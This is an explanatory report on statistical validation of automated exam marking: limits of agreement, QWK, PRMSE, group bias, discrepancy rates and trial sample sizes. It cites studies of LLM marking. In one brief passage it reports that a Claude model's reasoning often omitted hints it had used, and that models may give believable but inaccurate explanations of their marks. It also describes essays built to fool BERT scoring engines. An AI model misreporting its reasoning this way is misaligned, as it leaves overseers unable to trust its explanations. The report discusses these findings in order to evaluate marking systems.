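A fixed band, a human benchmark and a count of changed grades are all tests of how closely a machine's marks match human ones. Critics reply that a machine can match human marks for the wrong reasons, for example by rewarding length. It can also mark one group of candidates more harshly than another, or give high marks to nonsense written to exploit it, with little effect on the limits of agreement.

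### A program that ignores the scripts

Suppose the human marks on a 100-mark exam average 65, with a standard deviation of 5. A program that gives every script 65 has no bias, and its differences from the human marks also have a standard deviation of 5. Its limits of agreement are therefore −9.8 and 9.8, which fall within a tolerance of ±10% of the total marks, even though the program uses nothing the candidates wrote.

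The Bland-Altman plot exposes the program immediately. If every automated mark is c, the difference is D = c − H and the mean of the two marks is M = (c + H)/2. Replacing H with 2M − c gives:

D = 2(c − M)

Every point therefore lies on a straight line with a slope of −2. A script with a human mark of 55 has a difference of +10, and one with a human mark of 75 has a difference of −10. Anyone who looked at the plot would see the problem, but readers would miss it if a trial published only the bias and limits.

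The program can also pass a test that compares its disagreement with examiners to the examiners' disagreement with each other. If two examiners' marks have the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of r, the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). The differences between the program's marks and either examiner's have a standard deviation of s, which is smaller whenever r is below 0.5.

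A more informative machine can do worse on this test. Suppose its marks have the same average and standard deviation as the examiner's and a correlation of 0.4 with them. Its limits are −10.7 and 10.7, so it fails the ten per cent band. The developer could make it pass by moving every automated mark 60% of the way towards 65, which would narrow the limits to −9.0 and 9.0 without changing how the machine ranks the scripts. A department that judges by limits alone therefore gives developers a reason to compress the marks.

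### Physics questions, plots and essays

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, observed a similar effect in real marking. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on three kinds of physics work, and averaged the models' marks to form a "committee" mark. For each, they reported the average size of the error and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two markers put the work in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

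Of the structured questions, 771 came from Durham University exams and 1,151 from GCSE papers, A level papers and textbooks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the results may not apply to students' work. The models marked the university questions without a solution. Their average errors on these questions were 20% to 25% of the marks available, and their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.61 to 0.69. On the other questions, giving the models the official solution reduced the committee's error from 12.7% to 8.3% and raised its rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.89.

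The plotting task used 100 laboratory submissions, each containing 14 scientific plots marked out of 5. Only three of the models could accept images. Their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.84 to 0.91, and their average errors were 4.2 to 7.1 marks out of 70, compared with 2.4 to 5.2 between pairs of human markers. The correlations are high partly because the AI-generated submissions averaged 40.7 marks and the students' averaged 64.3, a wide gap that makes ranking easier.

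For the essay task, five people marked 60 scripts, each containing five essays of about 300 words. They marked out of 100 in steps of 5. Yeadon and colleagues set aside five scripts from across the range of human marks as examples, which left 55 scripts, or 275 essays, for the test. The models marked these in three conditions: with no guidance, with the human markers' guidance, and with both the guidance and the marked examples. The last row of the table gives the human figures, with the error and rank correlation calculated between pairs of markers.

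| Condition | Average mark | SD of marks | Committee's average error | Committee's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |

The examples brought the average and spread of the automated marks much closer to those of the human marks and cut the committee's error by three-quarters, but the committee still had almost no ability to rank the scripts. No model in any condition had a rank correlation significantly different from zero.

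The study does not report limits of agreement, but its averages allow an estimate. With the examples, the committee's bias was about −2.3 marks. If the differences were roughly normal, an average error of 3.2 implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 and limits of about −8.5 and 3.9, well inside a ten per cent band. A program that gave every script 64 would have done equally well. It would also have been about 3 marks out on average, because the human markers agreed so little that their average marks for the scripts had a standard deviation of only about 2.9.

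Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove the models cannot judge essays. The human markers agreed so little that even a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only about 0.4 or 0.5 with the average of five of them. That estimate is uncertain, because the data are also compatible with no real agreement between the markers. The results do show that a model can have a low average error and still have no detectable ability to tell better work from worse. Successors to several of the models had appeared by December 2026, but a better model could not have extracted a reliable ranking from these human marks either.

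### What other measures add

Williamson, in the working paper for Ofqual, lists several measures for comparing automated and human marks. One is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which the New Zealand review used. When both markers use the same numerical scale, it can be written as:

QWK = 2 cov(A, H) / [var(A) + var(H) + bias²]

The fixed-mark program has a QWK of zero, because QWK is above zero only when the machine's marks vary with the examiner's. Unlike a correlation, QWK also falls when the machine is consistently harsh or compresses the marks. In the ten-script example, the machine never puts a weaker script above a stronger one, so the rank correlation is 0.99, but the QWK is 0.86.

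Another measure, the percent reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), estimates how well the automated marks predict a human mark free of examiner error. If h is again the standard deviation of one examiner's error, and that error is independent of the machine's, then:

PRMSE = 1 − [mean of D² − h²] / [var(H) − h²]

To estimate h², a department needs a second human mark on at least a sample of scripts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. Zero means the machine predicts the true marks no better than the average mark would, and a negative value means it does worse.

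The table applies these measures to invented machines. The human marks again have a standard deviation of 5, and h is 3. The correlations are Pearson correlations, but rank correlations would be almost the same for normally distributed marks.

| Machine | Limits of agreement | Correlation | QWK | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every script 65 | −9.8 to 9.8 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks scripts poorly, no bias | −10.7 to 10.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
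| Ranks scripts well, 6 marks harsh | −12.9 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −1.47 |
| Same harsh machine with 6 marks added | −6.9 to 6.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The harsh machine has the worst PRMSE in the table, yet adding 6 marks makes it the best of the four. A department that looked only at QWK or PRMSE might reject it, but the bias and correlation together show that its fault is easy to correct. The physics plots show the same distinction in real data. Claude ranked the submissions slightly better than Gemini did (0.91 against 0.88), but Gemini's marks were closer to the human ones, with a QWK of 0.93 against Claude's 0.80.

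PRMSE also depends on how much the candidates differ, but the limits do not. When the machine and the examiner both have errors of 5 marks, as in an earlier example, the limits are −13.9 and 13.9 for any group of candidates. If the human marks have a standard deviation of 10, the PRMSE is 0.67. If the standard deviation is 6, the PRMSE is −1.27, and giving everyone the average mark would be more accurate than using either the machine or the examiner.

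None of these measures shows whether the machine treats groups equally. A department can check this by calculating the standardised mean difference for each group, which is the bias within the group divided by the standard deviation of the human marks. Suppose the machine marks a tenth of the candidates, who all belong to one group, 4 marks too low on average and everyone else 0.44 marks too high. The overall bias is then zero. If the spread within each group is 4.8 marks, the difference between groups widens the limits only from 9.4 to 9.8 marks either side of zero, so the machine still passes a ten per cent band. With a human standard deviation of 10, the standardised mean difference for the smaller group is −0.4.

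A difference between groups can also arise because a machine compresses marks, pulling them toward the middle. If one group's work is weaker on average, compression will raise its marks even when the machine treats equally good scripts identically. Williamson describes a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang that therefore measured both the raw difference between automated and human marks in each group and the difference after adjusting for candidates' estimated true marks. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), quotes their finding that one scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently".

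The physics essays showed another kind of group difference. Human markers gave human-written and AI-written essays almost identical averages, 66.2 and 66.4, but the models gave the AI-written ones lower marks in nearly every condition. Comparing group averages can detect this, but, as in the New Zealand review, it works only if the human marks are fair.

### The right mark for the wrong reason

A trial that reports only agreement supports only the claim that the machine predicts human marks. Williamson distinguishes this from the stronger claims that the machine assesses the same qualities as an examiner, or assesses them better. For example, longer essays may tend to be better, so a program that rewards length could predict examiners' marks fairly well. Once students learned what it rewarded, they could write more without writing better, and it would no longer predict examiners' marks well.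 Limits of agreement calculated from essays that students wrote for human examiners would not reveal this problem.

Deliberate manipulation is a more extreme case. Williamson cites research by Lottridge and colleagues in which scoring engines built on BERT, an early language model, gave undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words, on-topic nonsense in complex language, and essays on the wrong topic. An older kind of engine, which used features its designers had chosen, was less susceptible. These findings may not apply to newer models, but a department can run similar tests on the software it plans to use. It can shuffle the sentences of a good answer, repeat a paragraph or replace the second half with nonsense, then check whether the mark changes as it should. Most of these tests need no human marks because the original answer serves as the comparison.

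Yeadon and colleagues gave the models false solutions to the school and textbook questions, for example with a number ten times too large. The committee's average error rose from 8.3% of the available marks with the correct solution to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to answers that the human markers had judged fully correct. The instructions told the models to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, which explains some of this. But the models' high agreement with human marks when they had the correct solution did not reveal that they would reject correct physics when given a false one.

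Asking a language model why it gave a mark is less useful because, as Morley and Walland (2025) warn in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, it may produce a believable but inaccurate explanation. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic gave an older Claude model clues to the answers. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning mentioned the clue in about 30% of the cases where the model had used it.

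### Ofqual's position in 2026

In a working paper published by Ofqual in January 2026, Williamson states that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, which means that the marks measure what the exam is supposed to assess. He also calls for evidence about fairness, transparency, human oversight and the effects on teaching. This evidence should come from the particular qualification and its candidates, and it should be stronger when the machine determines the mark than when it only checks a human marker. The paper sets no minimum for QWK or any other measure, and cites guidance from the testing organisation ETS that each threshold needs its own justification. The same guidance warns that differences between a machine and an examiner are not equivalent to differences between two examiners, because the machine may differ systematically, as with the repeated errors discussed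 earlier.

Ofqual's rules also require markers to consider all the admissible evidence in a candidate's response. Williamson points out that nobody could know without further investigation whether an AI system had based a mark on only the first half of an answer.

A separate rule prohibits using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark. Ofqual told exam boards this in September 2023, partly because its regulations require human judgement in marking and partly because of the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency (Ofqual, 2024). According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person". An exam board therefore could not satisfy the rule by showing that its software had very narrow limits of agreement. The rule covers regulated qualifications in England, such as GCSEs and A levels, but not university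 degrees.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the working paper, describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking but promising for checking human marking and training new markers. Yeadon and colleagues tested sharing the work by sending a person the answers on which the models disagreed most. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the committee's total error. On the essays, this method did worse than choosing scripts at random.

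Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, dated 18 November 2026, concerns coursework and the misuse of wearable technology. The rule on sole marking therefore appears to have remained in force in December 2026.

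### Do human markers meet these standards?

Supporters of automated marking can reply that human marking is rarely held to all of these standards. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology companies, points to fatigue and inconsistency among human markers and argues that AI need not be perfect to improve assessment. The statement cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. That figure also measures agreement, so it doesn't answer the questions about groups and manipulation. However, the project also referred low-confidence answers to people and kept records that let them examine every decision.

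Williamson cites a similar argument about transparency from the philosophers Zerilli and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that neural networks are not substantially more opaque than people, so it is unfair to demand fuller explanations from the networks. Morley and Walland acknowledge that two examiners can also give the same mark for different reasons. Maclure, another philosopher Williamson cites, replies that the networks should be compared with the institution, not with a single human mind. Exam boards train examiners, check their marking and review disputed results because individuals make mistakes. Morley and Walland add that an examiner can annotate a script and explain a mark to a supervisor, whose trust in that explanation rests partly on this system.

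Maclure's reply justifies demanding similar safeguards for a machine, but it does not show that the human system meets the statistical standards. Exam boards could calculate rank correlations, PRMSE and group differences for their examiners too. The manipulation tests matter more for software, because a trick that fools a machine could work for every candidate who learns it, while one that fools an examiner may fail with the next.

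Any marker, human or AI, would have failed a test of ranking the physics essays. Yeadon and colleagues recommend that departments check whether human markers can rank a set of work consistently before asking whether AI can mark it.

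## What a small share of extreme discrepancies shows

A machine that ranks scripts well and treats groups fairly may still occasionally give a script a badly wrong mark. Researchers sometimes respond to this concern by reporting a single percentage of "extreme discrepancies". How reassuring that percentage is depends on what they counted as extreme.

### Three meanings of "extreme"

A difference can be extreme because it lies outside the limits of agreement, outside a tolerance band, or beyond a gross-error threshold. The gross-error threshold is wider than the tolerance band, and a difference beyond it is large enough that someone should look for a fault, such as a missing page. On a 100-mark exam, a department might set the band at 10 marks either way and the gross-error threshold at 20.

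If the differences are roughly normal, the expected share outside any range from L to U is:

share outside = Φ((L − bias)/spread) + 1 − Φ((U − bias)/spread)

When L and U are the limits of agreement, the bias and spread cancel, leaving Φ(−1.96) + 1 − Φ(1.96), which is 5% however good or bad the marker is. The share can be different if the differences have an unusual distribution, as in the earlier example of a 5-mark question, where a fifth of them fell outside the limits. But by Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to any distribution, the share cannot exceed about 26% for any marker.

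The table compares four hypothetical machines marking a 100-mark exam. The faulty machine is identical to the precise one, except that it takes 40 marks off one script in every 100.

| Machine | Bias | Spread | Limits of agreement | Outside its own limits (%) | More than 10 marks out (%) | More than 20 marks out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0 | 2.5 | −4.9 to 4.9 | 5 | under 0.01 | 0 |
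| Erratic | 0 | 8 | −15.7 to 15.7 | 5 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Erratic and harsh | −10 | 8 | −25.7 to 5.7 | 5 | 51 | 11 |
| Faulty | −0.4 | 4.7 | −9.6 to 8.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty machine has the smallest share of scripts outside its own limits because the fault widens those limits. They still fit inside the ten per cent band, so the machine would pass even though one candidate in 100 loses 40 marks. The normal formula also underestimates these errors. With a bias of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 4.7, it predicts that about 2 scripts in 100,000 will be more than 20 marks out, when the true number is 1,000. A department can use the formula to estimate the share outside a tolerance band, but it has to count gross errors directly.

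The erratic machine is more than 20 marks out on about as many scripts as the faulty one. Its large errors are the extremes of its ordinary scatter, so there is no fault to repair, and the department would need a more consistent marker.

### ChatGPT's marks on a mechanical ventilation course

Jade and Yartsev's trial, the source of the ten per cent "usual acceptable range" discussed earlier, shows how easily a reader could confuse these percentages. Between 2020 and 2024, 215 postgraduate students on an online course about mechanical ventilation wrote 557 short answers about three patient cases. In each of five sessions, Jade and Yartsev gave the answers to ChatGPT 4o with a standard prompt and a marking rubric. They then compared the average of ChatGPT's marks with one human's mark out of 10.

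They report 4.49% extreme discrepancies but do not define the term. That is 25 of the 557 answers, close to the 28 that a normal distribution would put outside the limits of agreement, so the figure is probably the share outside the limits. If so, it is not evidence that ChatGPT marked well. About 63% of its marks differed from the human's by more than 1 mark.

The paper also contains two sets of limits. Its table gives a bias of −1.34, a standard deviation of 1.97 and limits of −5.21 and 2.52, which are consistent with each other. Its text gives a standard deviation of 1.55 and limits of −3.83 and 2.24, which are centred on −0.80 and so do not match a bias of −1.34. Averaging ChatGPT's marks over the sessions could reduce the standard deviation, but it would not move the centre. The journal version's abstract repeats the bias of −1.34 but gives no limits, so it supports the table's bias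 but does not show which standard deviation is correct.

With the table's figures, the formula predicts that 69% of differences will be more than 1 mark from zero, not far from the 63% that Jade and Yartsev found. Adding 1.34 to every automated mark would remove the bias, but about 61% of differences would still be more than 1 mark from zero, because the correction would bring many of the low marks into the band and push some of the others out. With the text's standard deviation of 1.55, the share after correction would be 52%, so removing the bias would not be enough on either set of figures. For 95% of differences to be within 1 mark, an unbiased marker would need a standard deviation of about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the table's figure.

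Other results from the trial agree. Cohen's kappa was −0.08, where zero means that two markers agree no more often than chance. ChatGPT's marks were fairly consistent from session to session, with a coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect consistency, so running it again would have corrected little. It disagreed with the human least on checklist items and most on items that called for evaluation or analysis. ChatGPT 4o is an old model, and these results are not a guide to current ones.

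### LanguageCert's review threshold

The percentage of discrepancies beyond a fixed threshold is more informative, provided readers know the threshold. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) give such a percentage for an English test in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*. LanguageCert, which runs the test, was studying its own system. Each of 2,394 people wrote two pieces, and each piece received a mark out of 32.

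When two of LanguageCert's human markers differ by more than a set amount, a Chief Examiner reviews the script. This happens to about 10% of scripts. The automated and human marks differed by more than that amount on 37 of 2,389 scripts for one task (1.55%) and 38 of 2,394 for the other (1.59%).

The paper does not give the size of the threshold, but its other results allow a rough estimate. On the first task, the automated marks averaged 17.65 and the human marks 18.10, with standard deviations of 5.37 and 6.24 and a rank correlation of 0.87. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3.1 marks and the limits of agreement are −6.5 and 5.6. If the differences are also normally distributed, 1.55% of them would exceed a threshold of about 7.5 marks, nearly a quarter of the mark scale. About 30% would exceed 3.2 marks, or ten per cent of the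 scale. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a discrepancy rate of 1.55%, 5% or 30% for the same marking, depending on whether it counted differences beyond the threshold, the limits of agreement or the ten per cent band.

Comparing the machine's 1.5% with the 10% for human pairs favours the machine, as Coniam and colleagues partly acknowledge. The human mark in the study was the final mark, normally the average of two markers' marks, and the Chief Examiner had already settled the large disagreements. Because averaging reduces random error, an unbiased machine exactly as accurate as one examiner would exceed the threshold on only about 6% of scripts when compared with the average of two. Averaging therefore accounts for part of the gap between 10% and 1.5%, and the Chief Examiner's corrections may account for more.

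The machine may still be more consistent than a single examiner. LanguageCert has planned a study with several independent markers that would test this properly. The 2025 paper also does not state whether its scripts overlap with the 2,232 that the developers used to train the system. Any overlap would make the machine look more accurate than it is on new work.

Errors at the top of the scale can also go unnoticed when the rate of reviews is low. The highest human mark on each task was 32, but the highest automated mark was 28 on the first task and 27 on the second. Any candidate who got the full 32 from human markers on the second task would have lost at least 5 marks under automated marking, which is probably too few to trigger a review.

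### How Linguaskill sent doubtful tests to examiners

LanguageCert's threshold works only when two markers have marked the same script. If the machine marks alone, the exam board has to predict which marks are wrong. Cambridge English did this for the Linguaskill Speaking test, and Xu and colleagues described the results in 2020. The method is still relevant, though the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

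On its own, the automated marker gave 56.8% of 9,286 tests the same CEFR level as the examiner. In 3.4% of tests, or about 316, the machine and the examiner were more than one level apart. Cambridge English regarded these as mismarked and designed rules to catch them. The system sent a test to an examiner if any of these conditions applied:

- The automated marker had low confidence in its score, because the response was unlike those in its training data.
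- The speech recogniser had low confidence in its transcript, which can happen when a candidate is not speaking English.
- The sound quality was poor.
- The automated score was below a lower cut-off or above an upper one, since the marker was less reliable at both ends of the scale.

The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for these rules and chose values that flagged 96% of the mismarked tests. The rules would have missed about 13 mismarked tests, or 0.14% of all 9,286 tests. They would probably catch a smaller share in future, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the thresholds and to calculate the 96%. In a subset of 284 tests that included unusual speaking behaviour, a threshold on the speech recogniser's confidence caught all 19 in which the candidate was not speaking English.

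With these rules in place, exact agreement on the CEFR level rose from 56.8% to 95.6%, and the root mean square error fell from 0.64 points to 0.16. The report also gives 100% agreement to within one level, which is presumably rounded, given the 13 tests the rules missed.

Most of this improvement appears to come from examiners' marks replacing the machine's. When an examiner takes over a test, the examiner's mark becomes the final mark, so the two always agree. The machine could hardly have achieved an error of 0.16 points by itself. A single examiner's mark had a reliability of 0.91, and a later check on 204 tests gave 0.90. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, as estimated earlier, each examiner's error was about 0.4 points. Even a flawless machine would therefore have had an error of about 0.4 points when compared with one examiner.

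If the marks left to the machine had an error of at least 0.4, they made up at most about a sixth of the total. This estimate is rough, because examiners may agree more closely on the kinds of test that the rules assigned to the machine. A more cautious calculation uses the CEFR levels. Disagreements fell from 43.2% of tests to 4.4%, so if the 95.6% agreement rate covers all the tests, examiners took over at least 38.8% of them, or about 3,600. Therefore, at most about 8% of the tests sent to examiners had been mismarked by more than one level.

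Xu and colleagues do not give the exact share of tests that examiners marked, but they acknowledge that it was a "large proportion" and that catching nearly all the errors meant sending many sound marks for checking. The 95.6% therefore describes the machine and examiners together, and is not evidence that the machine could have marked alone.

Cambridge English has since changed its arrangements. According to its *Quality assurance for Linguaskill Speaking and Writing*, examiners mark the extended responses in both components. In its annual report for 2025, Cambridge described automated markers for a new Certificated Linguaskill test as still in development.

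Cambridge English uses hybrid marking for writing in several of its other digital exams. Examiners mark the responses on which the automated marker has low confidence, unusual answers that might indicate malpractice, and a random sample. The random sample is important because rules based on confidence cannot catch errors in marks given with high confidence.

### Rules for bringing in a further marker

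Some exam bodies publish their rules for double-marked scripts. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, or IFoA, has two people mark every script without seeing each other's marks. For an exam with a single paper, a senior examiner re-marks the whole script in any of these cases:

- The two marks lie on either side of the pass mark.
- Both marks equal the pass mark.
- Both marks are fails, but their average is within 2 marks of the pass mark.

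The reviewer's mark then replaces the average of the original two. The Chief Examiner can order further reviews, so up to four people may mark a script.

None of these conditions depends directly on the size of the gap between the two marks. With a pass mark of 60, marks of 59 and 61 trigger a review, but marks of 62 and 85 do not, unless the Chief Examiner intervenes. The IFoA describes a difference of up to 10 marks as an "accepted industry norm", but a larger gap does not automatically trigger a review. The rule directs senior examiners to scripts whose result is in doubt. This makes sense for an exam with one pass mark, but it is a poor way to find faults in software, because if a machine gave 62 to a script that deserved 85, the candidate would still pass and the error would not automatically trigger a review.

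A rule based on the gap finds such cases wherever they fall on the scale. In one arrangement that Williamson describes, software marks each script as a check on a human marker, and a second person marks the script if the gap exceeds a set size. For the erratic machine in the table of invented machines, about 1,200 of every 100,000 scripts would need a second person at a 20-mark threshold, and about 21,000 at a 10-mark threshold. A department could combine the two approaches by reviewing every script with a gap above 20 marks and any script with a smaller gap that straddles a grade boundary.

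A large gap can come from a human error or a damaged file, as with the truncated essays in the New Zealand review, so the reviewer should not assume that the machine is wrong. Williamson also warns that people who see an automated mark before they judge the script may shift their own mark towards it. Having the person mark without seeing the automated mark removes this risk.

Sending only some scripts to people can also be unfair, because human markers may apply slightly different criteria from the software. Williamson recommends monitoring whether the rules flag some groups of candidates more often than others. When people check only a sample of automated marks and find a bad one, the board faces the harder decision of how much to re-mark. If it can identify the cause, it may be able to re-mark only the affected responses. If it can't, Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark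 everything.

### One per cent of 100,000 scripts

If 1% of 100,000 scripts have gross errors, 1,000 candidates receive a badly wrong mark. Even if every one of them lost 40 marks, the average for the whole exam would fall by only 0.4 marks. A trial of a few hundred scripts might contain very few such cases, or none.

The average matters to the exam board, but a candidate who loses a university place because of a 40-mark error is not helped by the accuracy of the other 99,000 marks. The risk also grows with the number of exams. A student who sits eight papers, each with an independent 1% chance of a gross error, has a 7.7% chance of at least one. If the errors depend on the student, perhaps because the software cannot read certain handwriting, they affect fewer students but affect the same ones repeatedly.

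Human marking produces large differences too, so a department should count them at the same threshold. Two examiners who each have an error of 5 marks, as in the earlier example, would differ by more than 20 marks on about 470 of 100,000 scripts. A machine with 1,000 gross errors would compare badly with them, but one with 100 might be an improvement. Appeals are not a reliable way to count errors, because candidates who received too many marks have no reason to complain and those who received too few may not realise it.

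A fault in IELTS, an English test used for visas and university entrance, went unnoticed for about two years. The software compared the words candidates typed into gaps with a list of accepted answers, and used no machine learning. According to Ofqual, which fined Cambridge English £875,000 in June 2026, the software marked 93,865 responses wrongly across 7.7 million tests taken between August 2023 and September 2025. As a result, 62,794 people received incorrect results for listening or reading. Cambridge English later corrected the overall scores of 21,717 of them, all but two by half a point on a scale from 0 to 9.

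Comparing the original overall scores with the corrected ones across all 7.7 million tests gives a bias of about −0.001 points and limits of agreement of about −0.05 and 0.05. These limits would fall within any plausible tolerance band, yet more than 20,000 people had received an overall score that was too low and 1,115 one that was too high. Cambridge English discovered the fault only while updating its error-monitoring system and spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation, support for candidates and measures to prevent a repeat.

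## How many scripts are needed to accept or reject a marker

The limits for the IELTS fault cover every test taken over two years, so they have no sampling error. A department deciding whether to use an automated marker may have only a hundred scripts. Another hundred from the same exam would give a slightly different bias and spread, and so different limits of agreement. The department needs to know how far its limits could be from the true ones before it accepts or rejects the marker.

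### The margin around each limit

In 1986, Bland and Altman gave an approximate standard error for each limit. If s is the spread and n the number of scripts:

standard error of a limit ≈ √(3s²/n)

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, use the fuller formula:

standard error of a limit = s × √[1/n + 1.96²/(2(n − 1))]

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty in the bias. The second is the uncertainty in the spread, which the limits multiply by 1.96. The second term is nearly twice the first, so most of the uncertainty in a limit comes from estimating the spread. The terms sum to about 2.92/n, which Bland and Altman rounded to 3/n.

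Multiplying the standard error by about 2 (more exactly, by the value from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom) gives a 95% margin. The table shows this margin in multiples of the spread, along with exact margins based on the factors in Carkeet (2015), *Exact Parametric Confidence Intervals for Bland-Altman Limits of Agreement*.

| Scripts | Approximate margin, either side | Exact margin, outwards | Exact margin, inwards |
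|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Halving the margin of error around each limit of agreement takes four times as many scripts. Bland (2004), in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, usually recommends 100, and notes that with 12 the margin is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between marks.

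The exact intervals extend further outwards than inwards, whereas the approximate ones extend equally in both directions. In simulations reported in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018), the true upper limit lay above the approximate interval in 7.4% of samples of 10 and 4.1% of samples of 100, instead of the intended 2.5%. Errors in this direction make a marker look better than it is, so a department with fewer than a few hundred scripts should use the exact factors, which statistical software can calculate.

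### The acceptance test

The department first fixes its tolerance band, then calculates the limits of agreement and a confidence interval around each. It accepts the machine only if the outer ends of both intervals lie inside the band. Lu and colleagues express this as two null hypotheses, that the true lower limit is below the band and that the true upper limit is above it. The department must reject both to accept the machine, so an inconclusive trial is not enough.

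Suppose an exam is marked out of 10 in steps of 0.1, and the department accepts differences of up to 1 mark. In the trial, the machine has no bias and a spread of 0.45, which gives limits of ±0.88. With 100 scripts, the approximate margin is 0.155 and the outer bounds are about ±1.04, so the department cannot accept the machine. With 200 scripts and the same bias and spread, the margin is 0.109 and the outer bounds are about ±0.99, so it can accept the machine. The exact factors give outer bounds of ±1.05 for the first trial and ±0.999 for the second, so the second only just passes.

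That pass also took some luck, because a trial's estimates usually fall a little above or below the true values. If the true bias is zero and the true spread is 0.45, the machine would pass a 200-script trial less than 40% of the time. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the department would need about 450 scripts for an 80% chance of accepting this machine and about 560 for a 90% chance.

The number depends mostly on how much room the machine leaves inside the band. Lu and colleagues calculated how many pairs of measurements would give an 80% chance of acceptance:

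| Band (either side of zero) divided by spread | No bias | Bias 0.1 of the spread | Bias 0.2 of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 538 | 1,174 | 14,307 |
| 2.3 | 271 | 403 | 1,174 |
| 2.5 | 110 | 128 | 203 |
| 3.0 | 33 | 35 | 39 |

On a 20-mark exam with a band of 2 marks, an unbiased machine with a spread of 0.8 marks would need 110 scripts. One with a spread of 0.91 would need about 540, and a bias of less than a tenth of a mark would more than double that. Correcting a small bias before the trial can therefore reduce the number of scripts needed by hundreds. The figure of 33 is of limited use because that is too few scripts to check whether the differences are roughly normal, as the formula requires.

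To use the table, a department needs a rough estimate of the bias and spread from a pilot. If the pilot differences are far from normal, the department can simulate the trial instead. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* did this for a breathing monitor with a band of 1.2 breaths per minute either way. The researchers drew 10,000 simulated trials of each size from an existing dataset and looked for the smallest size with an 80% chance of passing.

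Other researchers choose a sample size only to get a narrow margin of error around the limits. *Validation of the Posture Analyzing and Virtual Reconstruction (PAViR) System*, a study of a camera system that measures leg alignment, argues that power does not apply because Bland-Altman analysis tests no hypothesis. That is reasonable for a study that will only report its limits. But a department deciding whether to use a machine is testing a hypothesis, and even a narrow margin may be too wide if the limits are close to the edge of the acceptable band.

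### Failing the test and being a bad marker

The machine that failed with 100 scripts had the same bias and spread as the one that passed with 200. Its failure showed only that 100 scripts were too few to rule out a limit beyond 1 mark. To show that a marker is unacceptable, the department needs the confidence interval for at least one limit to lie entirely outside the band. If an interval crosses the edge of the band and neither lies entirely outside, the trial is inconclusive.

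In Bland and Altman's comparison of two peak-flow meters, 17 people were enough to reach a conclusion. The upper limit of agreement was 75.5 l/min, with a confidence interval from 40.9 to 110.1. Bland and Altman concluded that even on the most optimistic interpretation, the two meters could disagree too much.

In the ten-script example, the exact interval for the lower limit runs from −5.1 to −2.05. With a band of 2 marks, the whole interval is just outside, so even ten scripts are enough to reject the machine. With a band of 3 marks, the limits of −2.97 and 1.57 fit inside, but the interval crosses −3 and the department can't decide either way. (The trend in those differences makes the interval rough.)

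An undecided department can collect more scripts, but it should fix the final number in advance. If it repeats the test after every ten scripts and stops at the first pass, a poor machine gets many chances to pass by luck.

A significance test of the bias is no substitute for any of this. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, notes that researchers have used the paired t-test to assess agreement, although its result depends heavily on the variances. The test statistic is:

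t = bias / (spread / √n)

Suppose two machines each have a bias of 1 mark on 20 scripts. The first has a spread of 1 mark, so its limits are −0.96 and 2.96, and its bias is highly significant (t = 4.5). The second has a spread of 5 marks, so its limits are −8.8 and 10.8, and its bias is not significant (t = 0.9). Anyone who took a non-significant result as evidence of agreement would choose the second machine despite its much wider limits. The bias in the ten-script example isn't significant either (p = 0.09), yet those ten scripts were enough to reject the machine against a band of 2 marks.

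### Tolerance intervals, the total deviation index and counting

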